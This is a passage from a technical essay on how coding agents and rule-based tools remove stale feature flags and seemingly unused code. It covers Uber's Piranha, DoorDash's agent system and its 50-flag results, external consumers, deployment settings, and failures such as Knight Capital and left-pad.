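To create a flag at Uber, a developer registers it in a management system, specifying the share of users and the regions that should get the feature, and then adds a condition to the code. According to Uber's *Introducing Piranha* (2020), the company's mobile apps fetch the flag's value from this system when they start. Developers usually switch a feature on for a few users, then for more, until they either release it to everyone or withdraw it. After that, the flag's value no longer changes, and if the flag remains in the code, it is called a stale flag.

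Companies find stale flags with simple rules. Uber looks for flags that nobody has modified for a set period, such as eight weeks. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes a similar rule at the delivery company DoorDash, which selects flags that have not been modified for 90 days, that the code still refers to, and that are not archived, retired or on a list of exceptions. *How We Used AI to Clean Up 200+ Feature Flags* (Hagoel, 2026) describes a tool at Relevance AI that selects flags that have been on for everyone, or off for everyone, for at least 30 days. DoorDash's rule doesn't require this, so it also selects flags that someone set to 60% of users and then forgot.

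Removing a flag takes five steps:

1. Find every reference to the flag, including the constant that holds its name, the functions that read it and the tests that set it.
2. Establish the target value, the fixed value that will replace the flag.
3. Substitute the target value wherever the code reads the flag, and simplify the conditions.
4. Delete the losing branch, which can no longer run.
5. Delete any helper functions that only the losing branch used, and update or delete the tests.

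Suppose the code contains the condition `if new_checkout and order.total > 0`. If the flag's target value is true, the agent shortens the condition to `if order.total > 0`. If the target value is false, the condition can never hold, so the agent deletes the whole block. Both edits are mechanical, but a wrong target value makes the agent delete the wrong code.

### Which checkout customers use

The old checkout path (c) in the order service depends on this code:

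```python
def use_new_checkout(customer):
    return client.get_boolean("new_checkout", customer, default=True)

def checkout(order):
    if use_new_checkout(order.customer):
        return new_checkout(order)
    return old_checkout(order)
```

The client requests the flag's value from the flag server and uses the default in the code only if it gets no response. Suppose the team launched the new checkout, changed the default to true, and then discovered that some payments failed, so someone switched the flag off on the server for all customers and it has stayed off since. Every customer now uses the old checkout, although the only value in the repository is true.

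An agent that takes the default as the target value will delete old_checkout, the branch that customers use. The service will start normally and send every customer to the checkout with the payment fault. Tests are unlikely to prevent this. If they run without the flag server, they use the default and exercise the new checkout. Tests written for the old checkout will fail, but the agent expects this and deletes them in step 5.

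The agent should leave item (c) alone until it knows the value in production. The correct edit depends on that value:

| Value in production | Checkout in use | Correct edit | Result of trusting the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| On for everyone | New | Delete the old checkout, unless the team keeps it for emergencies | The same edit |
| Off for everyone | Old | Delete the new checkout, unless the team still plans to launch it | Every customer moves to the new checkout |
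| On for 60% of customers | Both | None until the team chooses one | 40% of customers move to the new checkout |
| On everywhere except Germany | Both | None while Germany needs the old checkout | German customers move to the new checkout |

### Flags that look stale but are still needed

Let v(u, t) be the flag's value for user u at time t, and v* the target value. Removing the flag leaves the program's behaviour unchanged only if

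v(u, t) = v* for every user u and every time t after the removal.

A rule that searches for flags nobody has modified is based only on past changes, and it may not show whether all users get the same value.

An emergency switch, or kill switch, can have the same value for every user for years and still be needed. Uber sometimes keeps the flag of a fully launched feature so that developers can switch the feature off from the server if it starts to crash the app. If an agent has removed the flag, the developers have to release a new version of the app to fix the crash, and users have to install it. Uber notes that most flags don't become emergency switches. But an emergency switch and a forgotten flag can have identical settings, so the agent needs to know the flag's purpose. It can look for a label in the flag system or ask the flag's owner.

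Other flags have different values for different users. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, reports that a flag may be fully rolled out for some customers but still active for others because of legal requirements, release schedules or experiment holdouts. A holdout is a group that a company keeps on the old version to compare it with the new one. An agent that looked up the flag for one customer could get the correct value for that customer and still remove a branch that another customer uses. It should request the flag's full set of rules, including any exceptions.

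*Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026), a post on DoorDash's engineering blog, gives the example of an experiment that reached 60% of users before its developers abandoned it. Replacing the flag with either of its values would change what some users see. Someone has to complete the rollout or reverse it before the agent can remove the flag without changing the program's behaviour.

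A flag's name can also mislead an agent. If the order service's flag were called disable_new_checkout, a value of false would mean the new checkout was on. The consultancy Akvelon gave its cleanup agent separate instructions for such inverted flags and for emergency switches. In a three-week trial with 13 flags, 10 of the agent's pull requests needed no major rework. Akvelon doesn't report how many of the 13 were inverted flags or emergency switches, so the figure doesn't show whether the separate instructions helped.

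### Piranha and Google's workflow

Uber's tool Piranha removes flags using fixed rules, without a language model. It takes the flag's name, the value to keep and the flag creator's name. It converts the source code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and searches it for calls to Uber's flag functions.

When Piranha finds a flag call that returns true or false, it replaces the call with the target value and simplifies the surrounding condition. It deletes calls that change the flag. In a second pass, it finds variables and simple wrapper functions that now always return the same value, and simplifies the conditions that use them. It also deletes tests whose labels set the flag to the opposite value. It skips flags that hold numbers, because Uber judged that supporting these rarer flags would take too much work.

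Piranha cannot correct a wrong target value. At Uber, a weekly job gets the stale flags and each one's target value (the value to keep) from the flag system, then runs Piranha on each flag. The flag's author reviews the result and can accept it, edit it or mark the flag as not stale. Uber points out that authors sometimes change teams or leave the company, so a reviewer may not know why the flag exists.

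Up to May 2019, Uber's tool Piranha had generated changes for 1,381 flags, and developers merged 65% of those changes without edits. By March 2020, Uber had used it to remove around 2,000 flags. InfoQ (2020) reports that 99.41% of the Objective-C changes passed automatic tests, compared with 71.46% of the Java changes. A later version works with several languages. In three case studies by Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues (2024), it deleted 210,000 lines of dead code and rewrote another 20,000 lines, though not all of this work involved flags.

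Google already had a rule-based tool for removing feature flags from C++ code, but it missed some cases, and the company wanted one that worked in any language. In *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) describe a workflow that finds the flag with ordinary search and edits the code with Gemini, the company's language model. The workflow gives Gemini the files and the flag's value, which Nikolov and colleagues call critical because the model has to replace each use of the flag with it.

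The tests were harder to search because developers often pass the code a made-up value in a variable whose name only resembles the flag's. Gemini first reads the code and its tests together and marks the test variables that stand for the flag. It then deletes the flag from both the code and the tests. The workflow checks that no references to the flag remain, builds the program and runs the tests.

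Gemini handled the main code well, including functions that became dead when their only caller was removed. But some tests check several flags at once, so deleting the whole test would also delete checks the project still needs. If Gemini can't repair such a test, a reviewer has to do it. Nikolov and colleagues give no success rate for flag removal.

### How DoorDash removes flags with agents

DoorDash has more than 56,000 flags in about 623 repositories, and 1,659 of them were stale in May 2026. Developers create about 2,300 new flags every month. The company estimates that removing a flag by hand takes one to two hours.

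A DoorDash flag appears in at least three places. One file defines its name as a constant, a second has a wrapper function that requests its value, and a third has the business code that calls the wrapper. Chandratre and Datar argue that tools such as Piranha can't follow this arrangement, because the three files are linked only by method calls and dependency injection. They may be underestimating Piranha, since it can follow simple wrapper functions, and 41 of the 50 flags in DoorDash's evaluation were true-or-false flags. Piranha wasn't tested on the same flags, so the evaluation doesn't show how many a rule-based tool could have removed.

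DoorDash's system works in two phases. In the first, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 collects the cleanup tickets for stale flags. It looks up each flag in the live experimentation platform through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other systems. The platform returns the winning variant and the share of users who have the feature. If a feature was abandoned at 0%, for example, the agent proposes to keep the original behaviour, regardless of the default in the code. It also searches the repository and lists the files that must change.

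An engineer then checks the proposed value for every flag. In the order service, the engineer would see that new_checkout was off for everyone in production. They could confirm that value, and the agent would keep the old checkout, or they could ask the team whether it still planned to launch the new one.

The second phase begins only after this confirmation. A separate agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, removes each flag in its own git worktree, a working copy of the repository. Up to four agents can work on a repository at once. In early experiments without worktrees, agents edited the same files at the same time and corrupted each other's changes. Each agent has at most one hour to replace the wrapper calls, delete the wrapper and the constant, and update the tests.

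Before it opens a pull request, the agent must build the program, pass the tests and run a linter. Tests must also execute at least 95% of the changed lines, although executing a line doesn't show that it works correctly. If a check fails, the agent tries to fix the problem and runs the checks again. DoorDash's servers repeat the checks on the pull request, and the flag's owner receives it for review.

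These checks can detect broken code, but they are poor at detecting a wrong target value. Code that always selects the new checkout can build and pass the remaining tests and the linter even if customers still use the old one. The live lookup and the engineer's confirmation are therefore the main protection against deleting the branch that customers use.

### Results for 50 flags

Chandratre and Datar evaluated the 50 most recent flag removals up to 14 April 2026, all in Kotlin repositories. They classed a flag as simple if the code checked it once, in one or two files. Medium flags involved three to five files, and complex ones involved complications such as nested conditions, values other than true and false, or extensive changes to tests.

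| Flags | Number | Accepted at once | Accepted after revision | Failed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 min | $2.69 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10.4 min | $3.46 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 17.7 min | $6.20 |
| All | 50 | 31 | 14 | 5 | 13.8 min | $4.79 |

The paper's headline success rate of 90% includes 14 pull requests that needed revision, usually one more attempt by the agent. Engineers accepted 62% without revision, about the same as the 65% that Uber's developers had merged without edits. The codebases and types of flag differed too much for this to show that the two methods are equally good. Still, using language models doesn't automatically produce more pull requests that developers can merge unchanged.

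At $4.79 per flag, removing all 1,659 stale flags would cost about $7,900 in model fees. By DoorDash's estimate, removing them by hand would take at least 1,659 hours. The fees don't include the time engineers spend confirming values, reviewing pull requests and finishing failed removals. The estimate for manual work is based on experience, not timed removals.

In all five failures, the agent deleted most of the dead code but missed one or two functions in a long chain that passed the flag's value from one to the next. An engineer had to finish the work, but the agent removed nothing that customers needed.

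The automatic checks missed many of the problems that led to further work. Forty-four pull requests passed DoorDash's server checks at the first attempt, and the other six did not because tests covered too few of the changed lines. Six of the 14 revisions were also for insufficient coverage. If these were the same six pull requests, which seems likely because the counts match, then the 44 that passed included all five failures and the other eight revisions, a total of 13, or about 30%.

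The paper gives two different accounts of why those eight revisions were needed. In one place, it attributes all eight to dead code the agent had left behind. In the breakdown by complexity, it attributes six to incorrect changes the agent had made to tests, and only two to unused variables.

This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that the system's limit is "one of completeness, not correctness". Unlike a leftover variable, an incorrect change to a test is an error of correctness. If the breakdown is right, the agent made at least six such errors, which reviewers found after the automatic checks had passed. The errors were in tests, not in the code that customers use, but an incorrect test can hide a later fault in that code.

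### The claim of no regressions

Chandratre and Datar write that they observed no bugs or regressions (faults that a change introduces into something that worked before) in the changed code across the 50 pull requests. The blog post makes the stronger claim that the system introduced none.

Fifty changes are too few to support the stronger claim. If each removal has a probability p of causing a regression, and the removals are independent, the probability of seeing none in 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The largest p for which this probability is at least 5% is

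p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The result is therefore consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate between zero and about 6%. At 6%, removing all 1,659 stale flags would cause nearly 100 regressions. The true rate may be far lower, but this sample can't establish that.

The calculation also assumes that DoorDash would have noticed every regression. If it would have noticed only a fraction d, the upper limit rises to 0.058/d, or about 12% when d is one half. The paper doesn't state how long anyone watched the changed programs after the pull requests were merged, or what they looked for. A wrong target value doesn't always cause a crash. Some customers might see an older page or a different price without anyone connecting the change with a flag.

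The paper doesn't report how often engineers corrected the value that the agent proposed. Its sample consists of removals that the system carried out after an engineer had confirmed the value, which would exclude flags that an engineer decided to skip. The result therefore applies to removals with human confirmation and can't show how safe the system would be without it.

DoorDash plans to approve some removals automatically. Chandratre and Datar's example is a true-or-false flag that is on for everyone and also defaults to true in the code. This would avoid the mistake in the order service, where the default and the production value differ. But an emergency switch can meet the same conditions, so DoorDash would still need a reliable list of the flags it wants to keep.

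### Other companies' results

One Atlassian team first gave its coding agent, Rovo Dev, a general prompt for removing feature flags. The agent missed important callers and broke tests, and correcting its work often took longer than removing the flag by hand. The team then wrote instructions specific to its repository, based on an earlier manual removal, and five of nine pull requests needed no manual changes. After the team had the agent revise the instructions following each failure, that number rose to eight of nine.

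Later, 29 of 31 removals succeeded without intervention. This share is higher than DoorDash's, but it comes from one team whose instructions were tailored to its own code. It also measures how much work the developers had to do, and the team doesn't report whether anyone checked for regressions afterwards. In the one failure among the nine, the agent missed logic that the project's tests didn't cover. The same gap in the tests could have let a wrong removal pass unnoticed.

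The Jira team at Atlassian has merged more than 500 flag-removal pull requests in 70 days. Each ticket includes the flag's type, the lines where it appears and the desired final state of the code, such as the branch to keep. An engineer can review the ticket before giving it to an agent. In the order service, such a ticket would specify the correct checkout to keep before the agent opened a file, if whoever filled it in had checked the flag's production value. The team doesn't report how many pull requests reviewers rejected.

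The language-learning company Duolingo built a working prototype of its flag-removal agent with Codex CLI in about a day and put it into use in about a week. The agent sent pull requests with "no real validation", and the company was still working on running the tests first. Neither Duolingo nor Hagoel gives a success rate. Hagoel lists complicated rollouts and flags with more than two values among the things the Relevance AI tool still needs to handle better. Chandratre and Datar write that the delivery company Glovo has also described such a system without publishing success rates.

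### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012 is the best-known example of why old code branches should be removed. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how several separate mistakes made the firm's abandoned Power Peg function dangerous.

Knight's order router filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, two years after Knight had stopped using Power Peg, the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest the function. Power Peg could now keep sending orders indefinitely, but this did no harm while nobody switched it on.

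In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The developers intended it to replace the old Power Peg function and reused the flag that had once activated that function. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

On the morning of August 1, the flag therefore selected the new code on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth. That server kept sending orders even after another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled.

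Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. Starting at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Staff then made things worse while trying to repair the router. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, but Power Peg was still on those servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they started the old function there too. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

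If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the reused flag could not have started its old function. But that doesn't justify guessing a flag's target value to remove the flag sooner.

DoorDash's agents sometimes left behind code at the end of a chain of unused code, which is usually safe if nothing can activate it. At Knight, the old function remained on a running server and a flag could still start it. After an agent's pull request is merged, someone should therefore check that every server has the new version before retiring the flag, and nobody should reuse the flag's name.

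## Users and settings outside the repository

A feature flag's production value is on a server, but the repository at least contains the code that reads it. The invoice helper (d) and the worker setting (e) have no visible use in the order service because whatever relies on them is somewhere else. In the formula P = m^k from the discussion of call graphs, k counts only references in the files analyzed. For these two items k is 0, so P = m^0 = 1, and even the best analysis of the repository is certain to classify them as unused.

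### Callers in other repositories

Suppose the shop's accounting program has its own repository. It installs the order service's code as a package, because both programs must write invoice numbers in the same way:

```python
# in the accounting repository:
from shop.invoices import format_invoice_number
```

If the agent deletes format_invoice_number, the order service still builds and passes its tests. The accounting program also keeps working until someone installs the new version of the package, perhaps weeks later. That person may know nothing about the cleanup.

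The agent should keep the helper. The service's manifest is a warning sign because it contains the name and version number that other projects need to install the service as a package. A project set up this way can have callers anywhere, so finding none in its own files is weak evidence that the helper is unused.

Code is only one kind of external consumer, as other parts of the order service show.

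| Item in the order service | Possible external consumer | What happens after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Published function (d) | The accounting program | The import fails after the next upgrade |
| Web endpoint | An old version of the shop's phone app | Customers who haven't updated the app get errors |
| Database view, a saved query that works like a table | An accountant's monthly report | The report fails when someone next opens it |
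| Field in a message | The warehouse program | The warehouse may treat the field as blank and carry on |
| Command-line script | A support employee who runs it by hand | The command is missing when the employee next needs it |

The message field is the easiest of these to remove without causing an error. If the order service writes a gift note into each message but never reads it, the field looks as if it is computed but never used. If an agent removes it, the warehouse still ships the parcels, but without the notes.

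### Hyrum's law

Teams try to limit what outsiders rely on by documenting an interface, the functions and behaviour they intend to support. According to Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, this stops working once a system has enough users, because each behaviour they can observe, documented or not, will have somebody relying on it.

Google applies the law to removal in the deprecation chapter of its software engineering book. Deleting a system changes its behaviour more than any other edit, so it reveals users whom smaller changes never affected. Google's engineers sometimes rename functions meant only for internal use, just to find out who has been calling them. Google also warns users of Abseil, its C++ library, that at a large enough scale any change may break some user's code.

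An agent can't assume that a function is safe to delete just because its name or folder marks it as internal. It also can't assume that a public class is meant for outside use. In Guava, Google's Java library, the Finalizer class is public only so that the library can load it by reflection, and the developers don't regard it as part of the published interface.

### Version numbers and deprecation periods

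Many library developers use semantic versioning to warn users about breaking changes, which can stop users' existing code from working. A version number has three parts, major.minor.patch. Developers raise the patch number for fixes, the minor number for compatible additions, and the major number for breaking changes. If the order service is at version 2.4.0 and the team deletes the invoice helper, the next version should be 3.0.0. Any release whose version number begins with 0 may contain breaking changes.

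The version number protects the accounting program only if its developers have told the package manager to stay below version 3. It does not protect the accountant's report, because a database view normally has no version number.

A deprecation period gives users time to move off the old system. Google distinguishes between advisory deprecation, which has no deadline, and compulsory deprecation, which sets a date after which the old system stops working. In Google's experience, an advisory warning slightly reduces new uses but rarely gets existing users to leave. Warnings from transitive dependencies also pile up until developers ignore them all.

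A compulsory deprecation works better when a team migrates the users itself and has the authority to break the code of those who ignore repeated warnings. An agent can add a deprecation warning to the invoice helper in seconds, but the helper is safe to delete only after someone has changed the accounting program to stop using it. The team should then delete the helper in a new major version, in case it has other callers.

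### How often library changes break other projects

*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) measured how well Java developers follow these rules. It examined 119,879 upgrades between successive versions of libraries on Maven Central up to 2018. The researchers' tool, Maracas, compares the compiled code of both versions and lists the changes that could stop another program from linking to the library. It then searches projects that depend on the library for code that the changes would break. The researchers left out parts of libraries that developers had marked as unstable.

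| Type of release | Upgrades | Share with a breaking change | Share of sampled clients that would break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 2,431 | 61.8% | 11.7% |
| Minor | 23,309 | 37.9% | 7.8% |
| Patch | 75,282 | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Initial development (version 0) | 18,857 | 26.7% | 16.8% |
| All | 119,879 | 22.0% | 7.9% |

Ochoa and colleagues found that 83.4% of upgrades followed semantic versioning. An earlier study of Maven Central found that minor releases broke compatibility as often as major ones, and concluded that developers paid little attention to the rules. Ochoa and colleagues reject that conclusion, but 20.1% of the minor and patch releases in their data contained a breaking change. That share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

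The five most common breaking changes were the removal of methods, fields, interfaces, constructors and superclasses. Not all of these removals were cleanups, because a renamed method can appear as one removal and one addition when two versions are compared.

Clients that used the changed parts usually broke, but most clients were unaffected because they didn't use them. Ochoa and colleagues think this is probably because developers make breaking changes in parts of a library that few clients use. A coding agent may not know which parts those are, so 7.9% is not an estimate of the damage that agents' removals would do.

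A small risk for each client can still be a large risk for a library with many clients. If n clients each had a 7.9% chance of breaking, independently of one another, the probability that at least one would break is

1 − (1 − 0.079)ⁿ,

or about 56% for 10 clients and 98% for 50. These figures are too high for most real libraries, because clients don't break independently. Removing a popular function breaks many of them at once, and removing an unused one breaks none.

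The study doesn't cover clients outside Maven Central, such as a company's private accounting program. It also counts only changes that break the link between two compiled programs, so it would not include a function that still exists but returns something different. Mens and Decan cite a separate study in which 2.3% of Java upgrades made the clients' own tests fail, though those tests may not cover the behaviour that changed.

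They also describe a study of 384 npm packages in which 11.7% of dependency updates introduced breaking changes, more than half of them through transitive dependencies. The library's developers usually fixed the problem within a week when they made the repair, while dependent packages that had to adapt took four months on average. If an agent's deletion breaks other projects, restoring the deleted function will therefore usually help them sooner than asking each project to change.

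### The removal of left-pad

The best-known case of unseen users involves left-pad, a few lines of JavaScript that add characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given length. According to npm, the company that ran the package registry of that name, the programmer Azer Koçulu lost a dispute with the messaging company Kik in March 2016 over the package name "kik". He then withdrew that package and 272 others from the registry, including left-pad, without warning the developers who depended on them.

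Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on March 22, npm began to see hundreds of failed installations a minute. Many of the affected projects had left-pad only as a transitive dependency.

Within ten minutes, another developer, Cameron Westland, published a functionally identical package under the same name, as version 1.0.0. The errors continued because widely used tools such as Babel depended on left-pad through a package called line-numbers, which required exactly version 0.0.3. Under npm's rules, nobody could reuse a version number, so the company had to restore the original from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

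Koçulu withdrew the packages because of the dispute, not because he mistook live code for dead code. The case is relevant to a cleanup agent because nobody could have learned from left-pad's own repository how many projects would fail. The agent that deletes the invoice helper does less harm, since older versions of the package remain available and the accounting program can go back to one of them.

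### One shared repository or many

An agent can see more users if a company keeps its projects in one repository, as Google does with most of its code. It could then search for format_invoice_number, find the import in the accounting program, change both projects in a single commit and run the tests of both. Google observes in its chapter on managing dependencies that most of the difficulties disappear when developers can see exactly how others use their code. Teams in the same company that keep separate repositories are more like separate organisations for this purpose.

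With separate repositories, no single commit can change both sides, so the order of the edits matters. Meta built a framework called SCARF to work out this order when it retires a product, because the product's code may span several languages and repositories. Engineers first remove the code in the phone app. They can then delete the server's definitions of which data the app may request, the server code behind them, the definitions of the stored data, and finally the data, in that order. If they deleted the data first, code that was still running could create more of it.

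Meta notes that links between such systems are often weaker than those between two classes in the same language, and that engineers may discover them only while testing a change. SCARF therefore has rules about how Meta's systems connect. A coding agent working in one repository has no such rules unless someone supplies them.

Searching even a shared repository can miss some users. Google reports that some of its teams depend on obsolete systems without knowing it. Code analysis may not reveal these dependencies, so the company also uses planned outages to find them. About 250 million lines of Google's internal C++ code depend on its Abseil library, which also has users outside the company. Google can search its internal code but not every outside project, so it promises not to break Abseil's interface without supplying a tool that converts users' code automatically.

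### Settings that only a deployment reads

A deployment is an installation of a program on the machines where people use it. Deployment-only configuration takes effect there but not in development or tests. It includes environment variables, start scripts, schedules for recurring jobs, and credentials such as passwords and access keys. It also includes the files that describe containers (packaged environments in which programs run) and the files that tell a cluster of machines which containers to run.

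An agent can miss such a use even when the code that reads the setting is in the repository. Pydantic, a Python library, can build the names of environment variables from a prefix and the names of a class's fields:

```python
class Settings(BaseSettings):
    model_config = SettingsConfigDict(env_prefix="SHOP_")
    payment_timeout: int = 5
```

This class reads the variable SHOP_PAYMENT_TIMEOUT, but it builds the name from a prefix and a field name, so a search for the full name finds only the line that sets it. If production sets it to 30 and the agent deletes that line, the service waits 5 seconds for the payment company instead of 30. The tests replace the payment company with a substitute that answers immediately, so they pass with either value. An agent should also search for the prefix and compare the rest of the variable's name with the fields of the class.

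Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, can make the names even harder to find. Its envFrom option lets a cluster file pass a collection of settings to a program by naming only the collection, so neither the cluster file nor the Python code contains the text SHOP_PAYMENT_TIMEOUT.

Deleting credentials or schedules causes a different kind of failure, which customers may not notice. Suppose a shop's nightly backup is the only job that uses a certain password. If an agent deletes the password, the backups stop but customers see no change. The repository's history can't restore the password if the shop followed good practice and never stored it there. Deleting the line that schedules the job also stops the backups, without even a failed login to alert anyone.

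### The missing worker setting

The environment variable (e) is in a settings file in the order service's repository. A start script on the production server loads that file and then runs the service with Gunicorn, a program that divides web requests among several worker processes:

```bash
# in production.env, in the repository:
ORDER_WORKERS=8

# in the start script, on the server:
gunicorn shop.app:service --workers "${ORDER_WORKERS:-1}"
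```

The characters `:-1` tell the script to use the value 1 if ORDER_WORKERS has no value. The failure then develops as follows:

1. The agent finds no line in the service that reads ORDER_WORKERS and deletes it from production.env.
2. The tests pass because they call the service's functions directly and never use the start script.
3. At the next deployment, the script finds no value and starts one worker instead of eight.
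4. The service starts without an error and answers the first requests correctly.

Suppose each worker handles one order at a time and takes half a second. Eight workers can process 16 orders a second, while one can process two. On a quiet night, nobody notices the difference. During a sale with five orders a second, the queue grows by three every second. After a minute, 180 orders are waiting, and the last will wait about 90 seconds. The staff will probably suspect the sale or recent changes to the checkout before they suspect a line that someone removed weeks earlier.

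The agent should keep ORDER_WORKERS. If it can't read the start script, it should ask whoever maintains the production server. If the team wants to remove the variable, someone should write the number 8 into the script and install the changed script on every server before deleting the line from production.env.

The failure is silent because the script has a default value. If the script instead stopped when the variable was missing, the deployment would fail at once and someone would restore the line. In Python, for example, `os.environ["ORDER_WORKERS"]` raises an error if the variable is missing, while `os.environ.get("ORDER_WORKERS", "1")` returns 1. Deleting a setting is harmless only if the default equals the deleted value on every server that uses it. Even then, a later change to the default will affect servers that the setting would have protected.

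### Agents' changes to deployment files

In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied how projects handle agents' pull requests that change both a program and its deployment files. They used 26,999 pull requests from June and July 2025, all merged by the end of August, in GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. Of these, 21,855 came from a later version of the AIDev dataset and 5,144 came from MOSAIC-3M, a dataset that also includes pull requests by people.

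About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests in each dataset changed both kinds of file, compared with 3.3% of those by people. Between 72% and 77% of these pull requests changed the files that control automatic builds, tests and releases, 16% to 19% changed container files, and 7% to 10% changed the files that set up servers and other infrastructure.

The researchers paired each mixed request with one that changed only the program, to separate the effect of changing deployment files from the effect of making a larger change. Both requests in a pair came from the same agent, affected similar parts of similar projects, and changed about the same number of program files.

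| Pairs of agents' pull requests | Median time to merge, program only | Median time to merge, mixed | Merged without outside review or comment, program only | Merged without outside review or comment, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDev (687 pairs) | 3.5 hours | 16.6 hours | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 2.9 hours | 2.2 hours | 42.5% | 56.2% |

In AIDev, mixed requests took much longer to merge and were slightly more likely to attract a reviewer. In MOSAIC-3M, the difference in time was not statistically significant, and the fall in outside attention was of borderline significance. The results conflict, so they don't show that deployment files reliably make people look more or less closely at an agent's work. Roughly half of the agents' mixed requests were merged without any outside comment, compared with 19% of people's. Those agent requests were typically merged in about half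 an hour.

Whether a person or an agent submitted a pull request may matter more for review than which files it changed. Among contributors without permission to change a repository directly, 82.7% of people's pull requests received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents'. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, Soualhi and Suleiman estimate that the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. This comparison includes pull requests that don't change deployment files.

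The study doesn't measure whether any deployment failed afterwards, or how many requests deleted a setting. Nearly all the mixed requests added or edited a deployment file instead of only deleting one, but removing a single line counts as an edit. The AIDev data lack the file lists for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests in the period, so that part of the study provides little evidence about Claude Code.

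Soualhi and Suleiman also point out that when a pull request changes the files that control automatic tests, it alters the procedure meant to check it, so a passing result is no longer independent evidence. Suppose one of these files sets a variable called RUN_PAYMENT_TESTS, and the payment tests run only if it has a value. If an agent deletes the variable as unused, the payment tests stop running and all the remaining tests pass.

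The researchers recommend that projects require someone other than the author to approve any change to deployment folders. GitHub supports this with a CODEOWNERS file, which assigns reviewers to particular paths. The researchers also recommend that agents build the containers and test the automatic procedures locally before submitting a change. The approval rule would protect ORDER_WORKERS only if the project had included production.env among the protected files. A container build would not detect a change to the number of workers, because it would succeed with one or with eight.

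### Where an agent can look for outside users

An agent has several places to look for users outside the repository, but each covers only some of them.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Published packages that declare a dependency | Private programs, and which functions each package uses |
| Download counts | That someone still installs the package | Who installs it, and programs that already have a copy |
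| Search across repositories | Imports, web addresses and setting names in other projects | Repositories the agent can't read, and scripts on servers or laptops |
| Deployment files | Start commands, schedules and settings | Changes made by hand on a server, and names built from a prefix |
| Owners | Agreements, yearly tasks and plans | Users the owner has never heard of |

The npm registry's rule for withdrawing packages combines some of this evidence. After the first 72 hours, developers can withdraw a package themselves only if no other package in the public registry depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single owner. For other packages, npm recommends a deprecation warning, which leaves existing installations working. npm (2020) based these conditions on decisions its support staff had previously made by hand. It says 300 is the right threshold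 in its experience, but gives no data.

The download limit partly makes up for a gap in the list of dependents. A private accounting program doesn't appear in the public registry, but npm counts a download when the program installs the package from there. But download counts vary over time and people can inflate them, according to OpenSSF's *package deletion policies*, guidance from an industry group for open-source security. A program that someone installs once a year would probably add nothing to last week's figure.

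The list of dependents can also contain false entries. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) reports that, after the left-pad incident, some developers published packages that depended on every package in the registry, so that each would have at least one dependent. npm removed them. If they had stayed, an agent that checked for dependents would have found one for every package and treated abandoned packages as in use.

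The best source for the invoice helper is a search across the company's repositories, because a registry would at most show that the accounting program depends on the order service, not which function it calls. For ORDER_WORKERS, the agent needs the start script or someone who knows the script. Meta's SCARF can identify the employees who still use an internal tool, so engineers can ask whether they agree to its removal.

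Sometimes there is nobody to ask. Google acknowledges that some of its projects are still in use but have no clear owner or maintainer, sometimes because the original developers have moved on to a replacement. Even a current owner of the order service may not know that the accounting program exists.

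## Using production records to judge what is unused

Production records can reveal users who don't appear in the repository and whom its owner doesn't know about. Execution logs list the programs or functions that ran, request logs list the web addresses requested, and counters show how often programs read each database table. If this morning's request log includes /orders/export, someone used the export function (a). The log shows the request even though the program looks up the function using a string.

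An agent can add each entry in a production record to the call graph as an edge or entry point. This can correct a wrong judgment that an item is unused, but never cause one. Mistakes arise when someone concludes from an empty record that an item is unused, because a record can be empty for other reasons.

| Item in the order service | Record that would show use | Why the record might be empty although the item is needed |
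|---|---|---|
| Export function (a) | A request for /orders/export | Nobody has needed a spreadsheet since recording began |
| Database driver (b) | A list of packages that the running service has loaded | The list comes from a test machine that uses SQLite |
| Old checkout (c) | A log of the checkout used for each order | The team keeps the old path for emergencies |
| Invoice helper (d) | A call logged by the accounting program | The accounting program doesn't log its calls |
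| Worker setting (e) | Eight running workers, where the default is one | Programs don't normally log the settings they read |
| Tax report (f) | A run in the scheduler's log | The log doesn't go back to the last run |

Records can also correct people's beliefs about which features are used. Eder and colleagues cite their earlier study of a business system in which nobody used 28% of the features. For more than 70% of those features, the lack of use surprised the people involved with the system.

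### Markers in suspect code

Ordinary logs seldom record individual functions. Developers can fill this gap with a marker, a line that records when it runs, placed inside code they suspect is dead. Feathers, in *Scythe*, describes a small tool for this purpose. In the order service, a marker in one of the export functions would look like this:

```python
def build_sheet(orders):
    scythe_probe("build_sheet")
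    ...
```

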